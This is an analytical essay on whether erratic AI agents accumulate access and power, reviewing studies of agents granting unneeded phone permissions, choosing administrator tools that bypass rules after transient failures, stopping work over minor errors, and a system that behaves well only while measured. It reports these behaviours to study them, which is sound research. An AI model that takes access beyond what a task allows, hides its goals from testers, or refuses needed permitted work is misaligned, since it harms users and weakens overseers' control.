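Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, doubts that we can learn much about real agents from these results, even where they apply. One objection is that the theorems show at most that many agents would avoid being switched off or would preserve their options, which is far from showing that they would take power over humanity. Most people would find more money useful, but few would rob a bank to get it, because they care about other things too.

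Thorstad's second objection is about how to count outcomes. Suppose the designers of an AI system replace its single "off" state with *Dreamland*, a large network of harmless states in which the system does things like count sheep, and which it can never leave. If Dreamland has enough states, the theorem implies that most ways of assigning rewards favour going there. If that prediction is right, designers can easily make AI systems harmless. If it is wrong because the system would regard these states as much the same, the number of states is a poor guide to what the system would choose.

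This is a serious problem for simple counting. A key that opens 90 identical broom cupboards doesn't give an office 90 times as many useful options as a key to one. Tarsney's argument about survival avoids the problem because it compares what an agent can do in each situation instead of counting states. But it doesn't determine whether an agent would prefer Dreamland to an ordinary room, since neither offers everything the other does.

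The third objection seems the strongest for AI systems that people have trained. An agent acts on the goals it has, not on rearrangements of them. A decent person isn't likely to harm an old lady who wants to cross the road just because there are many ways to harm her and only a few to help. Anyone predicting behaviour from such a count would have to show that the agent could easily have ended up with the rearranged goals. Training is meant to prevent that, although how well it does so is a separate question.

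Tarsney largely concedes this. The proofs describe what to expect from an agent whose goals are unknown, and Tarsney does not claim that the goals of real AI systems will be anything like random. But the proofs shift the burden of argument somewhat, because anyone who relies on an agent's indifference to power would need a reason to think its goals are unusual in this respect. Tarsney adds that even a 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent would seek power would be more than enough reason to worry. Turner and Tadepalli also say their results don't prove that anyone will build an AI system that seeks power over the world.

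### Random goals are different from random errors

The theorems don't apply to an actor that errs at random. If Pac-Man chooses between left and right by tossing a coin, the ghost kills him half the time. If he picks one of the three final outcomes at random and then heads for it, the ghost kills him only a third of the time. Turner and Tadepalli make the same distinction between turning a steering wheel at random and driving to a randomly chosen place.

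The difference grows with the number of steps. After 10,000 fair random steps, a walker is typically 100 steps from the start. A second walker, who goes straight to a random destination up to 10,000 steps away in either direction, ends up 5,000 steps away on average. The theorems concern actors like the second walker, whose choices over a long period all serve the same goal. An AI system whose mistakes change from one run to the next may be more like the first walker.

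The theorems imply that an actor that does pursue a random goal will choose the option with more possibilities more often than the one with fewer. They don't cover how long the results of each choice last, and unequal persistence can cancel this bias, as in the earlier break-even examples. Suppose an agent with Pac-Man's odds takes one more unit of access in four cases out of six and gives one up in the other two. If a supervisor later removes half of what it took, and nobody restores what it gave up, its holdings don't grow.

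The agent might try to stop the supervisor, as a clerk hoarding keys would hide them before the next inventory. Whether it succeeds depends on what the supervisor can see and do, and we can't learn that by counting possible goals.

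## Which way AI agents err, and whether the effects last

AI agents already make many small decisions about access, and researchers have begun to count their mistakes. Most tests check only whether agents take too much. Permission pop-ups on a phone are more informative because an agent can err by granting either too much access or too little.

Suppose a user asks an agent to set a morning alarm, and the clock app requests a permission. If the request is for notifications, the agent should grant it, because the alarm won't work without them. If the request is for the microphone, so that the user can stop alarms by voice, the agent should refuse or ask the user.

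### Permission requests on a phone

*"Allow" to Achieve, Over-Privileged Inadvertently* (August 2026) tested how four models respond to permission requests. The researchers inserted a pop-up request at the agent's third step in 67 everyday tasks across five apps. Each model ran each task four times, once with a request the task needed and three times with requests it didn't need, for a total of 1,072 trials. If an agent left a needed request unanswered, for example by going back to the home screen, the researchers counted that as a failure to grant it.

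| Model | Unneeded requests granted | Needed requests not granted | Net result of 100 requests if every error lasts | Net result if users reverse 90% of wrong refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 69.2% | 0% | +35 | +35 |
| Qwen3-VL | 56.1% | 4.5% | +26 | +28 |
| Doubao Seed 2.0 Lite | 26.8% | 25.8% | about 0 | +12 |
| GPT-5 | 25.6% | 32.4% | −3 | +11 |

The last two columns apply the measured rates to 100 requests, half of them needed, and subtract missing permissions from surplus ones. The permissions belong to the phone's apps, so the table shows how agents err with access, not how much power they gain. A wrong refusal differs slightly from mistakenly giving up a permission, because the app never had it, but the effect on the total is the same.

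Of the 50 unneeded requests, GPT-5 would grant about 13, and of the 50 needed ones it would fail to grant about 16. If every error lasted, the phone would end up about 3 permissions short. If users later reversed 90% of the wrong refusals and none of the wrong grants, fewer than 2 of the wrong refusals would remain, and the phone would have about 11 permissions too many. Both reversal rates are assumptions, because the experiment didn't follow what happened after the agent's answer. But if nobody revokes any wrong grants, a surplus appears once users reverse more than about 21% of the wrong refusals.

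Persistence makes little difference for Gemini and Qwen, because they are strongly biased towards granting. GPT-5 and Doubao come much closer to symmetric errors, although how close depends on one disputed item. When the user wanted to look up a contact, the contacts app asked for phone access so it could make calls. The researchers classed this as a needed request, but the experts who checked their labels disagreed about it. GPT-5 granted it in only 1 of 15 trials, and Doubao granted it every time. Without this item, the share of needed requests that GPT-5 fails to grant falls from 32% to about 15%, while Doubao's rises from 26% to 33%. GPT-5 then seems to lean towards granting and Doubao towards refusing.

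The direction of error also depends on the mix of requests, and the test had three unneeded requests for every needed one. At that ratio, 100 requests would leave GPT-5's user with about 11 surplus permissions even if every error lasted. To know which way GPT-5 errs in ordinary use, we would need to know how often real apps ask for permissions they don't need.

The mistakes also depended heavily on the situation. During a calendar task, the four models together granted a request in 26 of 32 trials when it seemed to come from the calendar app, but never when it seemed to come from a music app. In another comparison, the calendar app asked for the user's contacts so it could share playlists, which makes little sense. Qwen refused the request in all 10 trials during a music task but granted it in 13 of 14 during a calendar task.

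Opposite biases in different apps can therefore cancel out in an overall rate. GPT-5 granted 93% of the calendar app's unneeded requests for contacts but hardly any of the music app's unneeded requests. Even if it errs equally often in both directions across a phone's apps, surplus access could still build up in the calendar app. The researchers also used a setting that makes a model's answers as repeatable as possible and ran each trial once, so their results don't measure error incoherence.

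GPT-5's errors changed direction when the researchers added one instruction, to check whether the current task really required the permission. It then granted only 2.6% of unneeded requests but failed to grant 65% of needed ones. In the example with 100 requests, the phone would end up about 2 permissions short even if users reversed 90% of the wrong refusals. As in the earlier break-even calculations, a strong enough bias towards refusing can outweigh a large difference in how long the errors last.

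### What the phone itself revokes

Android, the operating system that the test imitated, automatically revokes the permissions a user granted to an app if nobody opens the app for a few months. Users can also allow access to the camera, microphone or location only once. These rules would limit how long some wrong grants last, so the assumption that none is ever reversed is too strong for apps that people have abandoned.

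It is more realistic for apps in regular use, because the automatic rule depends on whether people use the app, not on whether the app uses the permission. A clock app that somebody opens every day could keep an unused microphone permission for years, just as human staff and their programs keep permissions they don't use.

Wrong refusals can last too. A user whose alarm doesn't ring will probably look for the cause the same day. But after two refusals, Android stops showing the app's request, and the user has to find the right switch in the settings. If the missing permission causes only a minor inconvenience, many users may never look for it. A reversal rate of 90% is plausible for alarms but probably too high for permissions whose absence is less obvious.

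### Temporary failures and more powerful tools

Agents also choose among tools that they already have permission to use. In June 2026, *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues) introduced ToolPrivBench, a test of these choices. This is the 544-scenario test mentioned earlier as an example of a probable directional bias. Each scenario gives the agent a task and six tools, any of which could do the job. Three are ordinary, and three have more power than the task requires.

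The ordinary tools fail the first time the agent calls them, with a temporary error such as a busy server, and work the second time. An agent overreaches if it uses a powerful tool before trying every ordinary one. Yang and colleagues found that the 11 models overreached in between 3% of scenarios (Claude Sonnet 4.6) and 65% (Qwen3-8B, a small open model).

Failures made overreach more likely. GPT-5.2 started with a powerful tool in 5 scenarios. It switched to one after trying a single ordinary tool in 13 scenarios, and after trying two in 35. Fewer runs were still going at each stage, so the chance of switching rose faster than the counts.

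In one scenario, a user asked a small model, Qwen3-4B, to enrol a student in a biology course. The first tool it tried returned a message that the service was temporarily unreachable, with an instruction to retry. Instead of retrying, the model picked an administrator's tool that bypassed the enrolment rules.

In *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026) repeated the test on eight models in October. They also tested the three smallest with every tool working immediately. Qwen3-8B then used a powerful tool in 8% of scenarios, compared with an overreach rate of 57% when the ordinary tools failed at first. For the larger Qwen3-30B-A3B, the figures were 6% and 63%. Failures made no difference to Llama-3.1-8B, but it often reacted to an error by calling a tool that didn't exist.

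These rates are higher than they would be with reliable tools. If only one task in ten involved such failures, Qwen3-8B would overreach in about 13% of its tasks.

In another respect, the benchmark understates the problem because it stops counting overreach once an agent has tried all three ordinary tools, even though each would work on a second attempt. Parkinson and colleagues therefore also recorded whether agents used a powerful tool at any point.

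| Model | Overreached by the benchmark's rule | Used a powerful tool at any point | Finished without one | Did not finish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 57% | 70% | 6% | 23% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 38% | 77% | 19% | 4% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 19% | 63% | 4% | 33% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 18% | 87% | 6% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 6% | 16% | 51% | 33% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.5% | 8% | 12% | 80% |

Kimi K2.5 looks fairly careful by the benchmark's rule, but it eventually used a powerful tool in almost nine out of ten scenarios. Claude Sonnet 4.6 mostly erred in the opposite direction. It typically tried each ordinary tool once, received three errors, and stopped to report the failure, although a second attempt would have succeeded. It often added that it had deliberately avoided the powerful tools.

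Some of this behaviour is easy to change. Parkinson and colleagues added a label to every tool showing how much power it had. The labels halved Qwen3.5-397B's overreach as the benchmark defines it, but mostly because the model tried the other tools first. The share of scenarios in which it used a powerful tool at any point fell only from 77% to 73%. When the model was also told to use the least power necessary, that share fell to 39%. Labelling each tool with an irrelevant fact, its typical response time, raised DeepSeek's overreach from 19% to 31%, so results like these may not carry over to tools with different descriptions.

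Training also helps if it addresses this particular problem. Yang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to retry ordinary tools before turning to powerful ones, which cut its overreach from 65% to 27%. An existing method for training agents to refuse harmful requests worked well for that purpose but did little for tool choice. With one model, overreach rose from 50% to 61%.

Neither study tested the newest models. Parkinson and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 5.5 to draft their labels, but the most recent Claude model they tested was Sonnet 4.6.

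### Why this is not yet a ratchet

Temporary failures in ToolPrivBench are random, yet they push agents toward more powerful tools. The benchmark can't establish whether this apparent ratchet is real. An agent can't err by choosing too little power, because the ordinary tools are always sufficient. Each scenario also ends after one task, so the benchmark doesn't measure whether agents return to ordinary tools. An agent that starts its next task with an ordinary tool again hasn't accumulated anything, but one that has learned to go straight to the administrator's tool may keep doing so. To distinguish the two, researchers could give the agent a second task with every tool working and record which one it tries first.

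Some wrong choices have lasting effects even if the agent goes back to ordinary tools. In 91 of the scenarios, the powerful tools make a permanent or long-lasting change where a temporary one would do. Three models overreached in this way at a higher rate per scenario than in any of the other four ways that Yang and colleagues distinguish. The rates were 53% for MiniMax-M2.7, 16.5% for GPT-5.2 and 6.6% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The mistake in these cases is choosing a longer-lasting effect, so an error's direction and its persistence are not independent.

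### Adding and deleting in software

Programming agents leave a record of what they add and delete, so both are easier to study. People tend to solve problems by adding something even when removing something would work just as well. Psychologists call this *addition bias*, and *More is More* (Santagata and De Nobili, 2024) tested for it in language models of the time.

They asked, for example, how to make two Lego towers of five and four bricks the same height with the fewest pieces. GPT-3.5 Turbo added a brick in 76% of its valid answers and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in all of its, while Llama 3.1 70B removed one 98% of the time. Both solutions are correct, so this was a preference, not an error. All three models are now long out of date.

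Goel, Steenhoek and Hu studied current models in *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (November 2026). They collected 7,660 successful patches, or sets of changes to a program, from 18 models, including GPT-6 Astra. They then undid each block of changes separately and reran the tests to see whether the program still did what the task required.

On the larger of the two benchmarks, the median model changed 2.33 times as many lines as the human developers who originally solved the same problems. Nearly all the difference was in test files, which check that a program works. In other files, the ratio was 1.09. On average, 88.7% of the code blocks in an agent's patch were necessary, compared with 86.4% for the developers. The developers scored 4.5 percentage points higher than the agents on a second check, which also covered the program's behaviour and used the developers' patch as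 a guide, but a check of that kind probably favours them.

The agents also almost always removed their temporary scripts and debugging messages before they finished. Only 154 of the 3,987 unneeded blocks of code came from steps in which the agent was exploring or debugging.

Goel and colleagues included only patches that passed the tests, which excluded any patch that deleted something the tests required, so they couldn't compare wrong additions with wrong deletions. But their attempts to remove unneeded code show how wrong deletions can arise. When they asked agents to check their own patches, the agents found 36% of the unneeded code, but about a third of the code they flagged was needed. Automatically deleting every block that the available tests didn't require removed 67% of the unneeded code, but more than half of what this method deleted was necessary, and 11% of the patches no longer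 solved the task.

Data from real projects suggest that contributions made with coding agents are less likely to delete tests than comparable contributions with no sign of an agent. *Testing with Coding Agents* (Milanese, Salzano and colleagues, October 2026) compared 18,375 contributions developers made with agents' help and 95,759 with no sign of an agent, from the same 391 Java projects. Among contributions of equal size in the same project, the odds of adding tests were 1.50 to 1.58 times as high when an agent took part, and the odds of deleting tests were 0.51 to 0.77 times as high. If 10% of human contributions deleted a test, between 5% and 8% of those with an agent would.

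*How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (Ogenrwot and Businge, 2026) found a similar pattern in code generally. Human contributions deleted clearly more lines than agent contributions did, while the difference in added lines was small. This evidence is weaker because the study compared contributions across projects without adjusting for size, which can mislead. In the data that Milanese and colleagues used, human and agent contributions changed tests about equally often overall (60% and 59%), but among contributions of equal size within the same project, the odds of changing tests were 1.65 times as high with an agent.

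These results are compatible with those of Goel and colleagues. Agents wrote many tests in both studies, and neither study implies that they fill programs with useless code. It is unclear whether the extra tests are mistakes. When Goel and colleagues planted small bugs in the patched code, the agents' tests caught 68% of them, compared with 46% for the tests already in the same files. Milanese and colleagues did not determine which old tests should have been deleted, so human developers may be deleting too many.

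If agents do delete too little, the reason may be the same as for surplus keys. Milanese and colleagues cite an experiment in which three programming agents repaired failing tests but did worst on outdated ones, which still passed without checking the program's current behaviour. A failing test stops the agent's work, as a locked door would, while an outdated test that passes doesn't interrupt it.

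### How long the agents' additions last

The closest thing to a measure of persistence is Rahman, Begoug and Shihab's work on how long lines of code survive. Weighting every contribution equally, they found that an agent's line was 17% less likely to change at any given moment than a human line in the same project. In their later paper, they report that other researchers have reached different conclusions, including one group that found human lines lasted longer than those of every agent it studied. But human developers made most of the changes to agents' code, whichever way Rahman and colleagues counted the changes. So at least in these projects, how long an agent's additions last depends mainly on how much attention people give them.

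These studies follow only lines that somebody added. They don't show how often agents wrongly delete a line, or how soon anyone restores it.

### What an agent carries into its next task

Many agents start every task with the same instructions and permissions, and keep nothing they noted or concluded during the last one. If such an agent chose a needlessly powerful tool in the morning, it won't remember that in the afternoon, so its mistakes can't build up in its memory.

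The effects of an agent's errors can still build up outside the agent after it is reset. Permissions it granted on a phone, accounts it opened and code it added to a project all remain. Forgetting may make these effects last longer, because an agent that doesn't remember opening an account won't think of closing it. Someone else then has to find the account, without the agent's notes about why it exists.

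*Always-On Agents*, a June 2026 survey by Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, uses "always-on" for agents whose behaviour depends on what they have kept from earlier tasks. An agent that wakes once a day qualifies if it reads its notes. Running without a break is not enough if the agent forgets everything between requests. An always-on agent may keep memories, unfinished commitments, passwords or permissions. A stored password can give it access long after the user meant that access to end.

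The survey covers 435 works and records which operations on stored information each of them deals with.

| Operation | Works that cover it |
|---|---|
| Retrieving stored information | 269 |
| Writing it | 200 |
| Auditing how the agent used it | 88 |
| Forgetting it | 66 |
| Rolling back its effects | 27 |

Researchers have thus paid far more attention to storing information than to removing it or undoing its effects. None of the 27 works on rollback reports how often recovery succeeds after stored information has been corrupted, or what resources it requires. Ding and colleagues searched specifically for work on deletion, permissions and recovery, so their search probably doesn't explain the imbalance. The gap has narrowed, as the share of works that deal with forgetting, auditing or rollback rose from 12% in 2023 to 46% in 2026.

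The survey supports the conclusion that published designs give agents many ways to keep things and few ways to undo the consequences, but a count of papers doesn't measure what agents do. Companies may have built ways to revoke an agent's access without publishing anything about them, and a method described in a paper may never reach a product.

Agents can also lose stored information permanently. To save space, they often replace detailed records with summaries, which may leave out a date or reference number that a later task needs. Nobody notices the gap until that task comes up, and by then the original may be gone. An agent could therefore lose useful details from its memory while it accumulates permissions, so the two need to be counted separately.

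One line of work in the survey describes how an agent's stored notes can gradually weaken the rules about when it must ask for confirmation. During routine use, the agent does more and more without asking, even if no user intends this. Agents would accumulate authority this way if the opposite change, in which notes make an agent ask more often, were rarer or easier to reverse. Users would probably notice unnecessary questions sooner than missing ones, but this is a guess.

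No published study appears to follow both kinds of error in one deployment and record how long each lasts, but the methods exist separately. The pop-up study distinguishes wrong grants from wrong refusals, and Rahman and colleagues follow individual additions for months. Researchers could combine these methods by logging every request an agent answers on real phones, asking people to judge a random sample of the answers, and noting when anyone reverses one.

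## The argument that incoherent AI would not accumulate power

An AI system that fails erratically may seem unlikely to build up resources, because its mistakes should lower its holdings as often as they raise them. Written out in steps, the argument is:

1. On long tasks, AI systems fail mostly in erratic ways, not by consistently pursuing a wrong goal.
2. Erratic failures gain resources as often as they give them up, and in equal amounts.
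3. Both kinds of effect last equally long.
4. The system's expected net gain is therefore zero.
5. Without a net gain, a system can't reach dangerous power through its mistakes.

This argument is a reconstruction. Sohl-Dickstein came closest to it in a 2023 essay arguing that more intelligent systems tend to be less coherent and are therefore unlikely to pursue a wrong goal with superhuman skill. But that essay was about goals, and Sohl-Dickstein did not claim there, or in later work with Hägele and Gema, that gains and losses of resources cancel. To get from erratic failures to no accumulation, someone would have to add premises 2 and 3. Premise 4 follows from those two, so the argument depends on the other four premises.

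### Evidence that AI systems fail erratically

Sohl-Dickstein's evidence was a small survey of fourteen colleagues. Some listed 60 animals, people, organisations and AI models, then one group ranked them by intelligence and another ranked them by coherence. Within each category, the entities ranked as smarter were mostly ranked as less coherent. However, the raters disagreed widely about coherence, and Sohl-Dickstein pointed out that a clever entity may look incoherent only because people find its aims harder to understand.

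Hägele and colleagues used measurements rather than opinions. They gave each task to the same model about 30 times and split its error into squared bias and variance. The tasks included multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, repairs to real software, and safety questions, such as how the model would respond to being disconnected. They tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the open Qwen3 family, all from 2025 and since surpassed by newer models.

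The split is easiest to follow for software, where each repair comes with tests that the program should pass. If a test passes in a share $p$ of the runs, then

$$\underbrace{1-p}_{\text{error}} \;=\; \underbrace{(1-p)^2}_{\text{squared bias}} \;+\; \underbrace{p(1-p)}_{\text{variance}}.$$

| Runs in which the test passes | Error | Squared bias | Variance | Error incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
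| 0 of 30 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 15 of 30 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 27 of 30 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.9 |

For a single test that sometimes fails, error incoherence is the pass rate. A model that improves from 15 passes in 30 runs to 27 therefore becomes more incoherent by this measure, although it fails only a fifth as often. With several tests, the measure also depends on whether the same ones keep failing. For example, two tests with an average pass rate of 50% give an error incoherence of 0.5 if each passes half the time, but 0 if one always passes and the other never does.

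The clearest result was that errors became more incoherent as reasoning got longer. Harder questions take longer, so Hägele and colleagues also compared long and short attempts at the same question. Long attempts were about as accurate as short ones, but their errors were much less consistent.

The effect of a model's size was less clear. Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors on easy questions and somewhat less consistent errors on the hardest ones, though therend on the hardest questions was noisy. In another experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained small models to imitate a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As these models got larger, their bias fell faster than their variance, which means they learned the right target sooner than they learned to reach it reliably.

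*Capable but Unreliable* (2026) supports premise 1 for some failures but not others. It compared repeated runs by agents from 11 model families. On tasks where an agent sometimes succeeded, failed runs drifted away from the sequence of tools that successful runs shared. Agents tended to take the same wrong path each time on tasks they always failed.

Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than the pursuit of a goal nobody trained the system to have. In their summary of the work, they give the example of an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, and the plant melts down. They add that a system could still consistently pursue a bad goal that its developers had trained into it by mistake.

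### Objections to the measure

Critics objected that error incoherence measures the share of error that comes from variance, not how much error there is. One asked whether a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 should reassure anyone, since its error incoherence is almost 1 however dangerous its rare errors may be. Sohl-Dickstein agreed that the measure is separate from total error, and the team reworded its summary to make this explicit. But Sohl-Dickstein thought such a model would be much safer than one with those two values swapped, because any wrong goal it pursued would probably differ between copies and change over time.

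The argument is reasonable for coordinated pursuit of a goal, but accumulation depends on the number of errors. Suppose developers reduce an agent's error rate from one action in 100 to one in 1,000, while users give it 100 times as much work. It then makes ten times as many errors. If gains and losses keep the same balance and last as long as before, its holdings also grow ten times as fast, regardless of its error incoherence.

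The formula for multiple-choice questions can also exaggerate how erratic a model is. *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (2026) points out that if each attempt gives a single answer and the most common answer is correct, practically all of the error counts as variance, whether the model is wrong in one attempt out of 30 or in ten. If the most common answer is wrong, the formula can still score identical mistakes as largely incoherent. For example, a model that gives the right answer in 12 attempts out of 30 and the same wrong answer in the other 18 has an error incoherence of about two thirds. For most of their results on the leading models, Hägele and colleagues asked for a probability for each option instead of a single answer, but they report the same overall pattern either way.

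*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* offers a different explanation for the link between incoherence and long reasoning. A question may have only one answer that a short argument can plausibly support, but several that a long one can. The difference between long and short attempts would then come from the questions, not the models. This is a fair objection to conclusions about how models work, but it matters less for premise 1, because an agent working on such questions would fail erratically whatever the cause.

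A more serious limitation is that bias is defined only relative to a correct answer. Hägele and colleagues acknowledge this, and Kinne (2026) argues in *The Blind Spot in AI Safety* that it makes the measure unsuitable for judging systems in open-ended use. A model's outputs could move steadily away from reality in one direction while it continued to pass the same tests. Kinne has a commercial interest in this point because she founded a company with a method for detecting such drift, but the point applies directly to resources, since nobody has a correct figure for how much money, storage or access an agent should hold after a year of varied work.

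A test for bias may miss a system that deliberately hides its goal. If the system behaves well whenever researchers are measuring it, its errors in the test may be random. Sohl-Dickstein replied to critics that such a system would show up as bias because it would consistently bring about an outcome that people didn't want, but this is true only if the test includes a situation in which the system acts on its goal.

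These objections weaken premise 1 without refuting it. Long tasks do seem to produce many erratic failures, and knowing that helps in choosing a remedy. Hägele and colleagues found that averaging several of o4-mini's answers reduced variance in proportion to the number averaged but left bias unchanged. Similarly, a majority vote across independent runs makes an error rarer only if it occurs in fewer than half of them. If an agent wrongly grants a permission in 20% of its runs, a majority vote of five runs lowers that rate to about 6%. If it wrongly grants another permission in 60% of its runs, the vote raises that rate to 68%.

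Hägele and colleagues warn that averaging is often impractical for agents, because an agent usually can't reset the world and try again. Voting before the agent acts avoids that problem, but it takes five times as much computing and works only if someone knows which decisions are important enough to vote on.

### Why erratic failures need not be symmetric

Premise 2 doesn't follow from premise 1, because a model's errors can vary from run to run and still all go in the same direction. Suppose an agent receives the same request for an unneeded permission in 30 runs. It correctly refuses 24 times and grants the permission 6 times. Its error incoherence is 0.8 by the formula for software tests and nearly 1 by the formula for multiple-choice answers. Yet all six errors are mistaken acquisitions, because an agent can't err by granting too little when the right answer is to grant nothing.

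Errors can also be symmetric when error incoherence is 0. An agent that always grants unneeded microphone access and always refuses needed notifications has an error incoherence of 0, but its errors are symmetric if the two requests are equally common. Error incoherence therefore can't establish whether errors are symmetric.

Balanced errors in an agent's reasoning can become unbalanced when the agent acts on them. Suppose an agent buys storage for a job that needs 10 units, and the provider sells storage only in blocks of 10. The agent is equally likely to estimate the need at 9, 10 or 11 units, so its estimates are right on average. If it estimates 9 or 10, it buys one block, which is correct, but if it estimates 11, it buys two. On average, it buys 3⅓ more units than it needs per job.

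If the job needs 11 units instead, the correct purchase is two blocks, and estimates of 10, 11 and 12 leave the agent short by the same amount on average. The errors would cancel if both kinds of job were equally common. But people often design jobs to fit what they can buy, and then jobs that just fill a block are more common than jobs that just exceed one.

An agent that knows its estimates are unreliable may also deliberately hold more resources. Suppose its errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 units, and each unit it is short does nine times as much harm as each unit it has too many. The agent minimizes expected harm by holding about 13 units more than it expects to need. If the standard deviation doubles, the best margin doubles to about 26. A more erratic agent can therefore end up with more resources by correctly allowing for its errors, even though its estimates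 aren't biased.

Training can also add a directional bias. If developers reward an agent for finishing tasks but never penalise it for keeping access afterwards, it has a reason to take too much access and no reason to give any back. Hägele and colleagues believe that the targets in their tasks were well chosen. They worry that where a training goal is badly specified, the errors it causes will make up most of the remaining error as models improve, because other kinds of error will shrink.

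The measure also leaves out resources that an agent gains or loses during a successful task. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* classified 6,967 mistakes in 2,518 long runs and found that agents deleted data or corrupted systems even in runs that counted as solved. In software repair, a run that passes every test adds nothing to the measured error, no matter what the agent deleted or kept. To test premise 2, researchers would have to compare what an agent holds before and after each run with what it should hold. The phone-permission experiment did something close to this, and two of its four models were strongly biased towards granting permissions.

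### Equal persistence and an average of zero

The experiments on error incoherence don't support premise 3, because nobody followed the effects of an error after the task ended. Hägele and colleagues warn that, in the real world, variance usually accumulates unless something actively corrects it. Correction would restore the balance between gains and losses only if it worked equally well on both, which is unlikely for errors like GPT-5's with phone permissions.

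Mistakes in long runs are also hard to find. The classification of 6,967 mistakes became a test for six AI judges, and the best one correctly identified the first mistake in fewer than a third of runs. If reviewers are no better than this, most corrections will probably come from people who notice that something they need is missing, so surpluses will tend to last longer than shortages.

A company can make premise 3 true by design. It can run each task in a temporary copy of a computer system, give the agent passwords that expire when the task ends, and then delete everything the agent created. Mistaken gains and losses then last only until the task ends. This works less well for agents that manage the same accounts or projects for months, since their users want most of the effects to last.

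Even if premise 3 is false, an agent's holdings may level off while they are still harmless. For example, an agent whose surplus permissions all lapse after 90 days may never have enough of them to matter.

Even when premises 2 and 3 both hold, individual agents can gain a great deal, as in any fair random walk. If a company runs 1,000 copies of an agent and the danger comes from whichever copy has the most access, an average gain of zero does not show that the deployment is safe.

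An agent's power can also change while its count of units stays the same. If an agent, by mistake, gives up read access to ten old files and gains administrator rights to ten databases, it has the same number of permissions as before. Premise 4 bears on premise 5 only if the units measure power, and there is no agreed scale for that.

### Whether undirected resources are dangerous

The best case for premise 5 is that resources are much less dangerous when no goal directs their use. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) contrasts ordinary malfunctions with systems that strategically seek power. Radioactive contamination from a damaged nuclear plant is hard to clean up, but it isn't trying to spread or to avoid removal. Carlsmith compares the more worrying failures to a heat-seeking missile that pursues the wrong target, because the system competently does something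 its designers didn't intend.

Carlsmith accepts that systems that don't seek power may cause a lot of harm. But that harm is more easily limited to what their existing power allows, and they won't try to keep that power when people intervene. Carlsmith therefore finds it much harder to see how people would fail to contain the problem before it threatened humanity's future.

The careless clerk, who doesn't hide the surplus keys, is a harmless case of this kind. If an AI system gains surplus access only through erratic mistakes, one thorough review should likewise be enough to remove it, at least until new mistakes add more.

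However, accumulation weakens the other half of Carlsmith's reassurance, because the power a system already has no longer sets a fixed limit on the damage it can do. Suppose an agent should be able to change 10 databases but has gradually acquired access to 200. If its next serious mistake deletes one database at random, the extra access doesn't increase the number lost. If the mistake is a command that deletes everything within reach, the damage is 20 times as large. Accumulated access can therefore make an industrial accident much worse even if the system has no goal.

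Resources that an incoherent AI accumulates may also be used toward a consistent goal later. An intruder who takes control of an agent gets all of its access and can use it for a single purpose. A routine model upgrade might have a similar effect, because the new model usually inherits the old one's accounts and permissions. If the new model is more coherent and has a wrong goal, it can pursue that goal with everything the old model collected by accident.

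A system could also be incoherent by the standards of this debate and still use its resources effectively. *Notes on the hot mess theory of AI misalignment* describes a thought experiment in which the US Congress, or a randomly chosen person, could achieve almost anything. Neither consistently pursues one goal, but both would probably acquire money and influence to get whatever they wanted at the time. In a discussion of *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, one commenter objected that a stronger party can harm a weaker one without being more coherent than it.

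Sohl-Dickstein had already conceded part of this in a 2023 essay, which suggests that an entity's effectiveness is roughly its total capability multiplied by the share of that capability it applies coherently. If a new system is ten times as capable as an old one, but the coherent share falls from 80% to 40%, the new system is still five times as effective. According to *Notes on the hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, Sohl-Dickstein later called it worryingly plausible that people could lose control of a collection of such systems.

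Premise 5 is therefore most convincing for agents that are erratic, isolated and regularly reviewed. It also concerns only power gained by mistake. The theorems about random goals suggest that many goal-directed agents might seek power deliberately, and such agents could accumulate it even if their errors cancelled out.

### Why incoherent actors might lose resources instead

The objections so far suggest that an erratic system could gain more than the argument allows. It could also gain less, because incoherent actors waste what they have and more coherent ones may take it. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, gives the example of a company that cycles through three chief executives with different priorities. One tries to expand into textiles and the next cuts everything outside the main business, so the company keeps paying to start and stop the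 same projects. In another, two people who want to go to different places take turns driving the same car, and they get less far in either direction than one driver would.

Grace gives the example of an AI assistant that buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week. It then accepts an upgrade that adds morning classes and raises the price to $7, followed by a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evening. The user now pays $6 a week and can't go to the morning classes. Each choice looks reasonable by itself, but the assistant weighs money and convenience differently each time. As a result, the user pays the gym $1 a week more than for the original membership.

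The gym has no reason to return the money. If recipients always keep what the system loses by mistake, while owners demand back what it acquires by mistake, its losses will last longer than its gains and its holdings will shrink. The conclusion that the system won't accumulate power would then be true, even though premise 3 is false.

Competition would have this effect mainly on resources that only one party can use at a time. If an agent overpays for computing time, it loses money to the seller. But if an agent mistakenly receives permission to read a database, everyone else can still read it, so no competitor has a reason to take the permission away. An agent's mistaken losses may also be temporary if its owner refills its budget every month, much as the clerk's colleagues retrieve the keys they need.

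Grace expects pressure towards coherence from three sources. An agent that notices it is working against itself may change its preferences, its makers may change it because waste costs them money, and coherent competitors may outperform it. If this pressure is strong, incoherent systems will lose resources, but they will also become less common, which would undermine premise 1. The systems that replaced them would be better at using any resources they inherited.

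Nobody knows how strong the pressure toward coherence is. Grace notes that humans are still inconsistent after hundreds of thousands of years, and that the argument may not apply to a system without anything like preferences. Sohl-Dickstein doubts that AI companies are directly pushing much for coherence, since they work to reduce the total number of errors rather than the share that are erratic. But fewer errors mean less waste, so some of the pressure Grace describes may already exist.

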